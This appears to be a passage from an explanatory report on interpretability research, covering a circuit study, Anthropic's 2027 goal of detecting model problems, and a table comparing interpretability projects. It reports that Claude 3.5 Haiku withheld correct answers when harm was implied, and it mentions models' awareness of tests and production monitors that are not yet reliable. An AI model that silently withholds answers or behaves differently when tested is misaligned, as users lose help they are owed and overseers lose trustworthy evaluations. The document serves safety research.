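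In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Purvi Goel and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question implied that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced this to refusal features that kept attention heads from reading the correct option, and suppressing one of those features restored accuracy to 93%. A description might have reported that the model was withholding the answer, but tracing the circuit also showed how it did so and made it possible to predict what would undo it.

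But that model was a year old at the time, and the study covers one behaviour on short questions. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full time on explaining models completely. The better case for their work is that it can independently check quicker methods, which can otherwise be checked only against each other.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

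In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He argued that people should not deploy very powerful systems without understanding them, and that such systems might arrive within a couple of years.

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that tools for translating activations into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is real progress compared with April 2025, when the company's best method took hours to explain one token and gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. It is still well short of the goal of reliably finding most of a model's problems. The tools' descriptions contain many false details, which is hard to reconcile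 with reliability, and nobody has a list of a model's problems to use in measuring what share the tools find.

"By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, which would leave Anthropic either less than a month or about thirteen months. The team's own horizon for research to affect safety work is up to 18 months, which extends past both dates to mid-2028. Meeting the goal would probably take either a sharp improvement in accuracy or a narrower definition of which problems count.

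### The record on the five measures

| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | unknown; size undisclosed | one property, awareness of tests | negligible | corrected safety tests at release |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 12 months | about 14 | answers to single questions; 59% right on one task | about 0.003%, by a rough estimate | public tool for audits |
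| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 months to publication; in use before release | unknown; size undisclosed | one layer; 60% to 80% of variance across the models studied | about 0.05% for Gemma 3 27B, by a rough estimate | audits before release |
| Ayonrinde and Lindsey, Qwen3.6-27B | under a year | about 100 | concepts that single tokens can express | not reported | public code and demonstration |
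| Goel and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a year | unknown; size undisclosed | one behaviour | not reported | account of how the model withholds answers |

The gap for Llama is calculated using 1 trillion parameters, and the gap for Qwen is calculated using Kimi K3. The compute estimates convert chip hours into operations at the rate Ameisen and colleagues gave for an H100. They assume 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.3 and 14 trillion for Gemma 3. The Gemma figure leaves out the first stage of training on summaries.
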